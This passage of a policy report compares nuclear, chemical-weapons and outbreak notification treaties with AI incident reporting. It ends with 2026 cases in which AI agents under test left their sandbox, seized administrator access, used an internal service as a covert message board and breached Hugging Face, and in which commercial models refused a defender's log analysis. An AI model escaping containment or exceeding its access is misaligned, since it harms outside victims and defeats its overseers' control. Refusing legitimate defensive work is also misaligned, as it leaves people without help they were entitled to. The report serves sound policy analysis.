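Forsmark's managers at first suspected their own reactors and sent about 800 people away from the plant, according to the Kyiv Post. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) reports that the national defense research institute heard about the supposed leak at 12:15 p.m. Swedish time and analyzed an air filter from Stockholm. The mixture of radioactive substances pointed to a reactor accident, and wind data showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union. Its researchers had a list of possible sites within about 45 minutes, because Sweden already ran a sampling network to detect nuclear weapons tests.

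Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened, according to Time. They then confirmed in a four-sentence statement that there had been an accident and that a reactor was damaged, but did not say when it had happened or mention radiation.

Sweden could have known sooner. Some of its radiation authority's 25 permanent monitoring stations recorded the rise on Sunday, but staff didn't start collecting the stations' data systematically until Monday. The hospital supplier's unread email in the earlier example is a similar failure.

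The Soviet announcement would have met a 72-hour deadline that started at the explosion, with four hours to spare. By then the fallout had been over Sweden for about a day. The delay probably did limited harm in Sweden, where farmers kept cows indoors if the grass was too contaminated and the authority never thought iodine tablets necessary. It probably did more harm in Poland, which began giving iodine to millions of children on April 29. Iodine protects the thyroid best when taken before exposure or within a few hours.

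### A duty to notify "forthwith"

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on September 26, 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it took effect a month later. It now has 136 parties, four of them international organizations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The United States, Russia and China all belong.

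The text in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) sets three conditions for a compulsory notice:

- the accident involves a listed type of facility or activity under the state's jurisdiction or control;
- radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape;
- the release has crossed a border, or may cross one, and could matter for radiation safety in another state.

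The state must then "forthwith" tell the countries that the accident may affect, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), what happened, when and where. It can notify those countries directly or through the IAEA. Further details must follow "promptly", including the assumed or established cause, the size and makeup of the release, the weather forecast, measurements, and any protective steps. The state has to supply only what it knows at the time and send updates at suitable intervals, a form of staged reporting that European cyber law adopted decades later.

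This trigger applies much earlier than the harm-based one in the American state laws on AI. Because it includes the words "likely" and "may," a government has to warn its neighbors about a reactor that is about to leak.

The convention's requirement to notify "forthwith" is stricter than a 72-hour deadline but harder to enforce, because it doesn't specify the hour at which a government is late. A government also cannot pass on what its plant operator has not reported. The convention sets no fines. Disputes go to negotiation and then to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of arbitration and the court when it joins. Uzbekistan did so in 2025, according to the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* page in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

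Military accidents fall partly outside the duty. The list includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which covers naval submarine reactors, but it does not mention nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" give notice of weapons accidents but do not have to. In a note from November 1986, the Resident Representative of China to the IAEA (1986) promised voluntary notice of accidents outside the list that might have radiological effects across borders, and the other four recognized nuclear-weapon states made similar promises. This compromise probably helped persuade the nuclear powers to join. States negotiating an AI treaty would face the same choice over military and intelligence systems, and would probably make the same concession.

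### Help on agreed terms

Governments adopted the Assistance Convention on the same day. The table summarizes its main rules, based on the Centre for International Law's text of the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

| Matter | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Requests | A state may ask any other party or the IAEA for help, even if the accident began elsewhere. The other party must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms. |
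| Command | The requesting state directs the whole effort on its territory. The helpers' own leader supervises their staff and equipment. |
| Confidentiality | Both sides protect confidential information and use it only for the agreed assistance. Helpers try to coordinate with the requesting state before they speak publicly. |
| Cost | Helpers may work for free. Otherwise the requesting state reimburses them. |
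| Immunity | The requesting state cannot arrest or prosecute accepted team members for what they do on duty, or seize their equipment. |
| Damage | The requesting state may not sue the helpers, and it takes over claims that others bring against them, except in cases of willful misconduct. |
| Ending | Either side may ask to end the assistance at any time. |

Without such rules, lawyers could spend the first days of an emergency negotiating them. The rule on damage would be especially useful in AI incidents, because a foreign expert might advise a hospital to switch off a system and a patient might then die. However, a state can reject the immunity and damage rules when it joins the treaty, so a team still has to check what protection it has in the country that asked for help.

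Under the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, each state decides whether it can help, and none is obliged to send a team.

### The emergency center in Vienna

The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre receives and checks reports around the clock, issues alerts and arranges help, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Nuclear emergency summit opens in Riyadh*. The centre has a permanent staff of 29 experts and more than 200 people on standby, according to an IAEA article reposted by Energy Jobline (2026). More than 1,500 users in 173 countries rely on the agency's systems for emergency notices and requests for help. The centre can cover most of the world with so few permanent staff, and at modest expense, because the response teams belong to member states.

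Those teams are listed in the Response and Assistance Network, or RANET, a register of the experts and equipment that each country could lend. Parties to the Assistance Convention must identify what they could offer, within the limits of their capabilities. By the IAEA's count, only 43 of the 129 parties have registered anything in RANET. Some of the others have little to lend, but the low number suggests that a treaty obligation alone is not enough to get countries to register what they have.

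In 2024 the IAEA learned of 178 events that involved, or might have involved, nuclear or radiological facilities or activities. National authorities reported some of them, and the agency discovered others through earthquake alerts or the news. In the year to June 2025, it says, states shared 35 events through its secure website. The two counts don't give a reporting rate because they cover different periods and kinds of notice, but they show why the agency's emergency center doesn't rely only on government reports.

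Both conventions require contact points that are available at all times. The IAEA sends them test messages, and only 42% confirmed receipt in 2024, down from 51% the year before. Yet participation in most of its larger exercises is high. Countries know the dates of many exercises in advance, which may explain part of the difference. An AI authority should send some of its test messages without warning to find out whether its counterparts would answer in an emergency.

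The exercises, known as ConvEx, range from communication checks to full accident rehearsals. The IAEA held 13 in the year to June 2025. The largest simulated a severe emergency at Romania's Cernavodă plant for 36 hours. After Romania made a simulated request for help, field teams from eight countries practiced measuring radiation there. An exercise like this can reveal practical problems that aren't apparent from the treaty, such as a team's equipment getting stuck at customs.

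The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from 0 for events without safety significance to 7 for major accidents. Governments rate their own events, mainly to explain them to the public. For example, after thieves took medical isotopes in transit on November 7, 2026, Mexico's regulator rated the theft at 1, and the IAEA lists the report under November 10. The duty to notify does not depend on a rating, so a government can't delay its warning by disputing the rating.

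### When governments wanted help

In December 2005, a worker building a pulp mill in Nueva Aldea, Chile, put a small metal object in his pocket. It was radioactive iridium that had fallen out of a device for inspecting welds. Chile asked the IAEA for help under the Assistance Convention, and the agency sent specialists who estimated the worker's dose and advised his doctors. By the end of the month, he was in a military hospital near Paris with rare experience in radiation burns. Surgeons there used dose calculations to decide how much tissue to remove, and treated the wound with his own stem cells.

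Chilean doctors might have found the French hospital on their own, but the treaty gave them a number to call and set the terms for the help. The case was also easy because only one patient was badly injured, the government had nothing to hide, and help that arrived days later could still save tissue.

Fukushima was a much harder test. An earthquake struck Japan at 2:46 p.m. on March 11, 2011, and a tsunami then flooded the plant's backup generators. The IAEA learned of the earthquake from its own seismic safety center about 90 minutes after it struck and contacted Japan. The Japanese government declared a nuclear emergency that evening. The agency passed on what Japan told it, but it had no mandate to judge how the accident would develop. Within a week, its director general, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo to ask for better information.

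Other governments had to judge the danger themselves. On March 16, the United States told its citizens to stay 80 kilometers away from the plant, while Japan was evacuating people within 20. Japan rated the accident at 4 on the INES scale on March 12, at 5 on March 18 and at 7, a "major accident", on April 12. If a reporting deadline had started to run only when the government recognized a major accident, Japan would have had a month before it began.

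At Fukushima, the conventions provided a working channel on the first day and a way to invite foreign monitoring teams soon afterwards, but they did little to make the information complete. In September 2011, member states therefore asked the IAEA to analyze emergencies and forecast their likely course as well as forward messages. Four of its recent exercises rehearsed this analysis and forecasting. An AI authority that could only forward a developer's reports would have the same weakness as the IAEA in March 2011 whenever the developer was confused about an incident.

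### When nobody reported anything

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that forms in nuclear fuel. The IAEA asked governments in the region for information, and none reported an accident. In November, Russia's weather service acknowledged very high readings near Mayak, a complex in the southern Urals that reprocesses used fuel. Rosatom, the state nuclear company that runs Mayak, denied that Mayak was the source.

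*Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017* (Olivier Masson and colleagues, 2019) combines more than 1,300 measurements from many countries and concludes that the ruthenium most likely came from Mayak. Russia has never accepted this conclusion.

Even if Masson and colleagues are right, Russia may not have broken the convention. The levels in other countries were too low to harm anyone, so Russia could have argued that the release had no "radiological safety significance" abroad. The source state makes that judgment first, and it has an interest in the answer. Governments could pool their measurements through the convention, but it could not make the source state admit responsibility.

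On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a Russian navy test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people. The nearby city of Severodvinsk posted a notice of a brief rise in radiation and then removed it. Two days after the explosion, Rosatom said that five of its employees had died while testing an isotope power source. Staff at a civilian hospital later told journalists that nobody had warned them their patients were contaminated. Within five days of the explosion, four Russian stations in the global network that monitors for nuclear tests had stopped sending data. Russia said that sending the data was voluntary.

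American officials later said that the accident had involved a reactor from a nuclear-powered missile. This matters legally because the convention covers any reactor but covers isotope power sources only in space objects and a few civilian uses. Either way, Russia could point out that no dangerous release had crossed its border. Russia made no public notification under the convention, and the convention had almost no effect in this case. The people who most needed a warning were doctors in Russia, whom the treaty does not cover.

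Monitors can also show that nothing has happened. In March 2026, during military operations in Iran, the emergency center tried to contact Iran's nuclear regulator and got no reply. The IAEA (2026) could still tell its board that instruments in neighboring countries showed no rise in radiation.

### Which of these conditions AI shares

The nuclear notification system depends heavily on independent detection. A government gains little by concealing a large release that its neighbors will detect within days, and a false report is risky for the same reason. Independent detection is only partly possible for AI incidents. The hospital supplier in the earlier example might notice a strange login, but it could not identify the responsible model from its logs the way Sweden detected a reactor accident from an air filter. Better attribution of agents, which GovAI recommends, would narrow this gap.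 If thieves copied a model's weights, or a model deceived its developer during testing, nobody abroad would have anything to measure.

A duty to notify is more valuable for AI than for nuclear power because other governments may have no other way to learn of an incident, but the duty is also easier to ignore. No instrument could give those governments the reassurance that Iran's neighbors had in March 2026.

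Even where an AI incident can be detected, the information may be spread among more people than in a nuclear accident, where the plant's single operator usually knows first. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may be more like farm pesticides, where reporting in the United States involves farm workers, doctors, poison control centers, laboratories and several government agencies. An AI emergency center modeled on the one in Vienna would need to take calls from people like the hospital supplier, as well as from official contact points.

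Governments should be able to adopt entry by invitation for AI incidents fairly easily, since a state is much more likely to accept a team that it can send home. But a private company usually owns the model, and a government's request for foreign help doesn't give the team access to the company's servers unless domestic law does. An AI team may therefore need invitations from both the government and the company. The company may also have more to fear from foreign helpers, because a team measuring radiation in a Romanian field learns how much radiation is there, while a team inside an AI developer could learn how to build or attack the model. The best helpers might work for a competitor or a rival state. A promise of confidentiality like the one in the Assistance Convention may not be enough to reassure the company, and the victims of an incident would probably welcome foreign teams more readily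 than the developer would.

Nuclear response teams also have more time than AI teams would. Radioactive cesium stays in the soil for decades, so a monitoring team that arrives in the second week still has useful work. Preparing for an AI incident would have to include remote access and agreed contacts, because an agent could copy itself many times before the experts set out. The eight teams in Romania could also compare their readings because they all measure radiation in the same units, whereas AI evaluators have no comparable unit for how dangerous a model's behavior is.

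The notification treaty's wording is easier to copy than the conditions it operates under. If an AI treaty required notice of any event that "may" cause serious harm in another country, the developer's government in the earlier case of stolen weights would have to warn others as soon as it learned of the theft. But the government might never learn of the theft, because the three American state laws would not require the developer to report it.

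## Chemical attacks, disease outbreaks and teams sent by treaty

The treaties on chemical weapons and disease outbreaks set deadlines in hours, unlike the nuclear conventions. The chemical weapons treaty gives inspectors 24 hours to begin an investigation, but no government has ever asked for one under that rule. After the two best-known attacks of 2018, international experts took two weeks or more to reach the scene. Governments use the outbreak rules constantly, and health officials often pass on a report within a day, but by then the outbreak may be weeks old.

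### Article X on paper

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out its inspections. A member can ask for help if it believes that someone has used chemical weapons against it, that someone has used riot control agents against it as a method of warfare, or that another state's forbidden activities threaten it. The table follows the text of OPCW's *Article X*.

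| Step | Limit | Latest time after the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The director-general tells the Executive Council and all members | Immediately | Immediately |
| The director-general forwards the request to members that have volunteered help | 12 hours after the request | 12 hours |
| The director-general starts an investigation | 24 hours after the request | 24 hours |
| The director-general reports to the Council | 72 hours | 96 hours |
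| The Council meets | 24 hours after receiving the report | 120 hours |
| The Council decides, by simple majority, whether to order further help | 24 hours later | 144 hours |

In the last column, the 72 hours run from the start of the investigation. The text could also mean that they run from the request, in which case the Council would decide a day earlier.

Investigators who need longer must send an interim report when the 72 hours end. They can then take up to 72 hours more, and can extend again as often as necessary, reporting to the Council each time. An AI authority could copy this arrangement, which allows for slow investigations but requires regular reports.

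People who have inhaled nerve gas can't wait six days for help, so the director-general must send emergency assistance without a Council vote if there is enough proof of victims and the need is immediate. Members can also help each other directly at any time.

The investigation establishes what happened and what help the country needs. It doesn't have to identify the attacker (International Peace Institute, 2017). That makes a 72-hour report more realistic, and a government may be more willing to admit a team that hasn't come to accuse anyone.

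Nobody knows whether the OPCW could keep to this timetable. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member since 1997 has requested either an investigation of alleged use or a challenge inspection, in which one state demands the inspection of another that has no right to refuse. The power to inspect without consent is of little use if no government is willing to invoke it. Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW until 2018, said in a speech that the reports of chemical attacks in Syria should normally have led to a challenge inspection, but that no member was willing to request one (Uzumcu, 2024).

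### A team that can leave within a day

In 2016 the OPCW created an emergency team, now called the Rapid Response and Assistance Mission. The OPCW's *Establishment of a Rapid Response Assistance Team* (2016) sets its minimum size at five inspectors, including an analytical chemist and specialists in explosives, chemical munitions, and health and safety. Üzümcü spoke of up to 15 people, according to The Sun's *What does an OPCW field mission look like?* The same article puts the normal preparation time for a fact-finding mission at two to four weeks. The team's members are existing staff with other duties, so the OPCW didn't have to hire anyone, and voluntary funds cover extra costs such as travel.

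If conditions allow, the team should leave within 24 hours of receiving the relevant information from the affected country. The equipment store has three hours to get the gear ready, according to Oman Observer's *Inside the mission to rid world of toxic arms* (2018). The gear includes handheld chemical detectors, kits for taking soil and medical samples, satellite phones, body armor and a kit for treating bullet wounds. On arrival, the team can identify the chemical, collect samples, and advise on sealing off the area, treating victims and protecting evidence.

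The OPCW designed the team to respond to attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups. According to the team's founding note, officials may not be able to tell at first whether a release is an attack or an accident, but the initial response would probably be the same. This is also true of many AI incidents. In the earlier example, the hospital supplier should cancel the stolen password whether or not a person told the agent to use it.

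A government asks for the team by calling the OPCW's operations center and must send a formal request within six hours. The OPCW's *Guidelines for States Parties Requesting a Rapid Response and Assistance Mission* (2016) includes a form that protects team members from arrest and their equipment from seizure. Because these protections often need approval from several ministries, the guidelines suggest that governments without an existing agreement read the form in advance and be ready to sign it quickly.

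The team has practiced several times. In January 2017 it took part in a tabletop exercise with 14 international organizations (OPCW, 2018). That December it trained with live chemical warfare agents in Romania, where staff from the World Health Organization (WHO) and Interpol also took part (OPCW, 2017).

There seems to be no public record of a real deployment of the team. The OPCW has sent experts to Britain, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Ukraine over the past decade, but it describes those operations as ad hoc. The exercises show that the team can do the work, but not how quickly it could get into a country that was not expecting it.

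Paperwork could cause much of the delay. Members must tell the OPCW in advance where its inspectors can enter, but by May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not done so. Only 51 members had given permanent clearance numbers for the inspectors' aircraft, up from 47 in the 2019 edition of the OPCW's *Update*, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies. Meeting these obligations requires almost no resources. Governments would probably be at least as slow to arrange an AI team's access in advance, since companies would also have to agree.

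### Salisbury and Douma

On March 4, 2018, a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England, and hospitalized a police officer. On April 7, a suspected chemical attack killed at least 40 people in Douma, a town near Damascus that Syrian government forces were besieging. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sent experts to both places.

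| Stage | Salisbury | Douma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for the OPCW | Day 10 (March 14) | Day 3 (April 10) |
| Experts arrive in the country | Day 15 (March 19) | Day 7 (April 14) |
| First work at the site | Day 17 (March 21) | Day 14 (April 21) |
| Report | Day 39 (April 12) | Day 90 (interim, July 6); day 328 (final, March 1, 2019) |

Britain asked for technical assistance under Article VIII, which sets no deadlines, instead of using Article X. The UK government's *Statement from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* notes that Iraq had done the same in 2016 and 2017. Ukraine has since used this route, and the OPCW sent it the report on a third visit in June 2025, according to CBW Magazine (2025). A government that chooses technical assistance receives the report and can decide who else sees it. Britain asked the OPCW to send its report to every member.

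If Britain had instead used Article X on March 14, the Council would have had to decide by March 20, unless the investigators needed an extension. The main OPCW team began work in Salisbury on March 21, the day after that deadline.

Britain had little need to hurry, because its own defense laboratory had already identified the poison and the patients were in hospital. It wanted independent confirmation that other governments would believe. Ten of the 39 days passed before the request, another five before the advance team arrived, and four more before the main team finished its fieldwork. The remaining 20 days were spent on laboratory analysis and writing the report. A team that left within 24 hours of the request could have saved at most about four of the 39 days.

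A second case that summer took longer. On June 30, two people in nearby Amesbury fell ill after handling a discarded bottle of the same poison, and one of them died. Britain asked for help on July 13, and the experts had finished their initial work by July 18 (OPCW, 2018). The public summary came out on September 4, 66 days after the poisoning (OPCW, *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out*, 2018).

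After the attack in Douma, the inspectors reached Damascus within a week but then spent another week a short drive from the site. Verdict reported that they were waiting for the United Nations to declare the route safe, after gunfire had forced its security team to withdraw. Western governments accused Syria and Russia, whose forces now controlled the town, of keeping the inspectors out. Russia denied this and blamed the delay on the American, British and French air strikes of April 14.

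The final report found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. A separate OPCW team blamed the Syrian air force in January 2023, almost five years after the attack.

In an earlier case, UN experts had come to Damascus in August 2013 to investigate older allegations and were there when rockets carrying sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta on August 21. Uzumcu recounts that snipers fired on the team and it lost an armored vehicle, but it got through on a second attempt. It began collecting samples five days after the attack. Already being in the country with an agreement in place helped the team more than a fast departure from The Hague would have.

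### Leaks from chemical plants

Industrial accidents have a much faster reporting rule. Under a 1980 US law, the person in charge of a plant must call the National Response Center, a federal hotline, immediately after learning that the plant has released more than a set amount of a hazardous substance (ten pounds for chlorine) in a 24-hour period. The Environmental Protection Agency's penalty policy counts the call as late if it comes more than 15 minutes after that person learns of the release, and sets higher penalties after one hour and after two. The nuclear convention sets no such precise limit for "forthwith."

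The ten-pound rule applies even if nobody is hurt. In 2020 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't fine companies, added a separate rule that requires a report within eight hours if a release causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. The state AI laws resemble the eight-hour rule but have no equivalent of the ten-pound rule.

### Outbreaks: 48 hours to assess, 24 to notify

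The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, require national officials to be able to assess a report of an urgent health event within 48 hours. If the event might be an international emergency, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Together these limits allow 72 hours, the same as the longer AI deadlines. The 48-hour limit prevents a slow assessment from postponing the notice indefinitely, but it starts only when the report reaches national officials, so a provincial office can still delay the notice by not passing the report on.

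The WHO can act on news stories or tips from doctors without waiting for a government to report an outbreak, and it can keep a source's name secret when there is good reason. It then asks the government whether the report is true, and the government has 24 hours to send an initial reply. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

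Officials use a flowchart to decide what to notify. A single case of any of four diseases always qualifies:

- smallpox;
- polio caused by a wild virus;
- human influenza caused by a new subtype;
- severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS).

For anything else, they answer four questions and must notify if at least two of the answers are "yes". Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread across borders? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

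The always-notify list worked well in April 2009. American laboratories identified a new influenza virus in two children in California on April 15 and 17, and the United States notified the WHO on April 18. The virus went on to cause a pandemic, but both children recovered, so a rule that required a death or serious injury would not have covered their cases.

The four questions are harder to apply. In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Thomas Haustein and colleagues (2011) sent ten invented events to the national offices that handle these notices. A median of 82% of the offices agreed with an expert panel on the five events the panel considered notifiable, but the median was only 51% for the other five. Officials recognized serious events fairly reliably but disagreed about which lesser ones they could ignore, so an authority that relies on judgment should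 expect many unnecessary reports.

Governments amended the regulations in 2024. The amendments create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. They leave the 48-hour and 24-hour limits unchanged. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, but the United States rejected them.

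### How often officials meet the deadlines

Public studies provide more evidence on how quickly outbreaks are discovered than on compliance with the treaty's exact deadlines. In *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, Emily Chan and colleagues (2010) found that, among outbreaks verified by the WHO, the median time from an outbreak's start to its discovery fell from about 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2009. The regulations' current deadlines took effect in 2007, but much of the improvement probably came from the internet and better laboratories.

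*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response to public health threats in five countries* (Aaron Bochner and colleagues, 2023) covers 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The target allows seven days to detect an event, one day to notify the responsible authority and seven days to complete the first response. Officials met the one-day notification limit in 71% of the events, the detection limit in 54% and the response limit in 49%. They met all three in 27%.

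The notices in that study went to authorities inside each country, so they don't show how often governments told the WHO on time. But the results suggest that reporting is the easiest of the three tasks, so an AI authority should measure detection and response as well as on-time reporting.

In *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region*, Benido Impouma and colleagues (2020) found that between 2017 and 2019 countries became faster at detecting outbreaks but slower at notifying the WHO. Better surveillance may have turned up smaller outbreaks that seemed less urgent, or officials may have grown more cautious. The timing data alone can't show which explanation is correct.

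### The first notices of COVID-19

On December 27, 2019, a doctor in Wuhan, China, told local health officials about several patients with an unusual pneumonia. On December 30, doctors there shared one patient's laboratory report, which listed SARS coronavirus. The next day, the city's health commission published a notice about 27 cases.

The WHO at first said that its office in China "was informed" of the cases on December 31. In a fuller account in June 2020, it said its staff had found the notice on the commission's website. The WHO asked the Chinese government for information on January 1 and again on January 2, and received an answer on January 3.

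Whether China was late depends on when the 72 hours began. If they began on December 31, when the national government sent experts to Wuhan, they ended on January 3 and China was just in time. If they began with the doctor's report, they ended on December 30 and China was late. China also took about two days to reply to the WHO's query, though the regulations allow only one. The laboratory report might have settled the question, because SARS is on the list of diseases that countries must always report, but the result was unconfirmed and the virus turned out to be a close relative of SARS.

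China probably did more harm by withholding information after its first notice than by any delay in the notice itself. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by January 3, but nobody published a sequence until January 11. Officials did not confirm that the disease was spreading between people until January 20. The regulations require governments to keep sending timely details, including laboratory results, but set no deadline in hours for these updates. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021), in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*, judged the system's formal procedures much too slow and thought the WHO could have declared an emergency on January 22 instead of January 30.

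An international team studying the origin of the virus reached Wuhan on January 14, 2021, more than a year after the first notice. Days earlier, the WHO's director-general had complained publicly that China had not finished approving the visit. The regulations did not let the WHO send the team without China's consent.

### Evidence that other governments will believe

Consent to a visit doesn't guarantee that the evidence will still be there. Syria's new government, which took power in December 2024, has welcomed the OPCW. In January 2026 an OPCW team went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have been chemical weapons. Syrian officials said the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier and had reportedly been destroyed there (OPCW, 2026). An agreement to admit an AI team should therefore require the host to preserve logs and model versions from the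 moment it asks for help.

The OPCW helps make its results credible by splitting samples and sending them to laboratories in different countries that have passed its tests. It currently has 29 such laboratories for environmental samples and 19 for medical ones. Four laboratories analyzed the Salisbury samples, according to the OPCW's *Incident in Salisbury UK* (2018).

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, soon challenged that system, saying that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, known as BZ. The OPCW replied that it had added a BZ ingredient to a control sample to check the laboratory's work. Russia still denied any part in the attack, but other governments could see why the trace was there. The argument over Douma lasted longer, and two former inspectors disputed the OPCW's conclusion. The team had gone two weeks without access to the site, and laboratory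 tests on the samples it brought back couldn't make up for that delay.

AI has no comparable network of laboratories. Digital logs would be easier to share than soil samples because every laboratory could have an identical copy. But a developer could alter the logs before anyone copied them, and the laboratories would then agree on a false record. Neutral experts are most useful if someone other than the developer secures the evidence first.

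### What early reporting can cost

On November 24, 2021, South Africa told the WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, soon named Omicron. Within days, dozens of countries had banned travelers from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Dutch officials later found the variant in samples taken before South Africa reported it, so it had already reached Europe by then.

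The regulations are meant to prevent this. A country that restricts travel or trade more than the WHO advises must give the WHO its health reasons within 48 hours, and the restrictions should not go further than necessary. But the WHO can't fine anyone or lift a ban, and governments under pressure at home have often ignored its advice.

A domestic safe harbor would not solve the same problem for AI, because other countries could still block a developer's model after its government warned them about a flaw. A competitor whose model had the same flaw might gain customers because it had not looked for it. Governments that want early warnings from abroad would have to agree in advance how to treat the country that sends them, and to check their own developers' models before banning a foreign one.

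## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 and how long reporting took

AI developers have generally taken much longer to notice an incident than to report it. Only three cases have public dates for every step, and some of those dates are approximate. In these cases, the developers took between 11 days and about ten weeks to notice what their agents had done, and then between one day and about four weeks to tell the victim.

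The table lists eight episodes. Dates are in 2026 unless stated.

| Case | Occurred | Developer noticed | Victim told | Authority told | Made public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok's sexualized images | From late December 2025 | Unknown | No notice needed | No notice needed | At once |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | May 24 to July 2 | Unknown, but weeks before September 4 | Apparently never | European Commission, date unknown | September 4 |
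| US visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | October |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | Mid-August | September 10 | September 10 | September 24 |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 8 to 13 | July 19 | July 20 | European Commission, by July 21 | July 16 by the victim, July 21 by OpenAI |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | July 18 | Late September | October 7 | October 7 | October 9 |
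| Break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | European Commission, before publication | From July 30 |
| UK AI Security Institute's test (Anthropic's model) | July | Unknown | Unknown | The institute is itself a government body | Full account in October |

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but some got stuck on tasks that may have had no solution and searched online for the answers. They inferred that Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, might have them.

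Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team sees one doing so |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue |
| July 5 | A second alert follows an outage; OpenAI takes the affected service offline |
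| July 7 | The tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 19 | A third alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role |

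Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the cutoff of the attack to July 13, six days before the alert that started OpenAI's investigation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by a swarm of autonomous agents. The company had informed law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected any OpenAI data.

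Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, so the companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident.

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that European Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI had told them about the incident before it became public. Since OpenAI found the connection on July 20 and published on July 21, the Commission presumably heard on one of those two days. OpenAI therefore told the victim, a regulator and the public within about 72 hours of the July 19 alert, so a legal deadline starting at that alert would have changed almost nothing.

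But the incident was still growing inside OpenAI. On the day of the alert, agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day but did not halt all training and use of the main model until July 25. On July 29 it shut down another version from the same family. An outside team arriving on the third day would still have had work to do, though OpenAI's own staff could perhaps have done all of it as quickly.

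Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, but the models refused because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to a model it could run on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. A response team that had already arranged access to suitable models could have helped it avoid the failed first attempt. A company without Hugging Face's expertise might have needed such a team much more.

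### The alerts before the breach

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. After the June 27 alert, responders found that agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the same service, so the responders took it offline and fixed several weaknesses. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, and the tests resumed two days later.

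Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

If a rule had required such events to be reported within 72 hours, an authority would have heard about the June 27 event by June 30, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The event would probably have counted as a control incident under the US guidance published that October, but no American law on AI clearly required anyone to report it.

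A report alone would not have stopped the agents. Staff who thought the test could safely continue might also have thought the event too minor to report, and the authority would have needed someone able to ask why the test was still running. Still, a company usually has a senior person approve what it tells a regulator, and that person might have asked the same question. A 72-hour deadline would have helped if an agent's unauthorized behavior inside the company had been enough to trigger the deadline.

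### What the authorities and outside investigators did

Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to Mission Local. The office later said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. The state's attorney general has opened an investigation.

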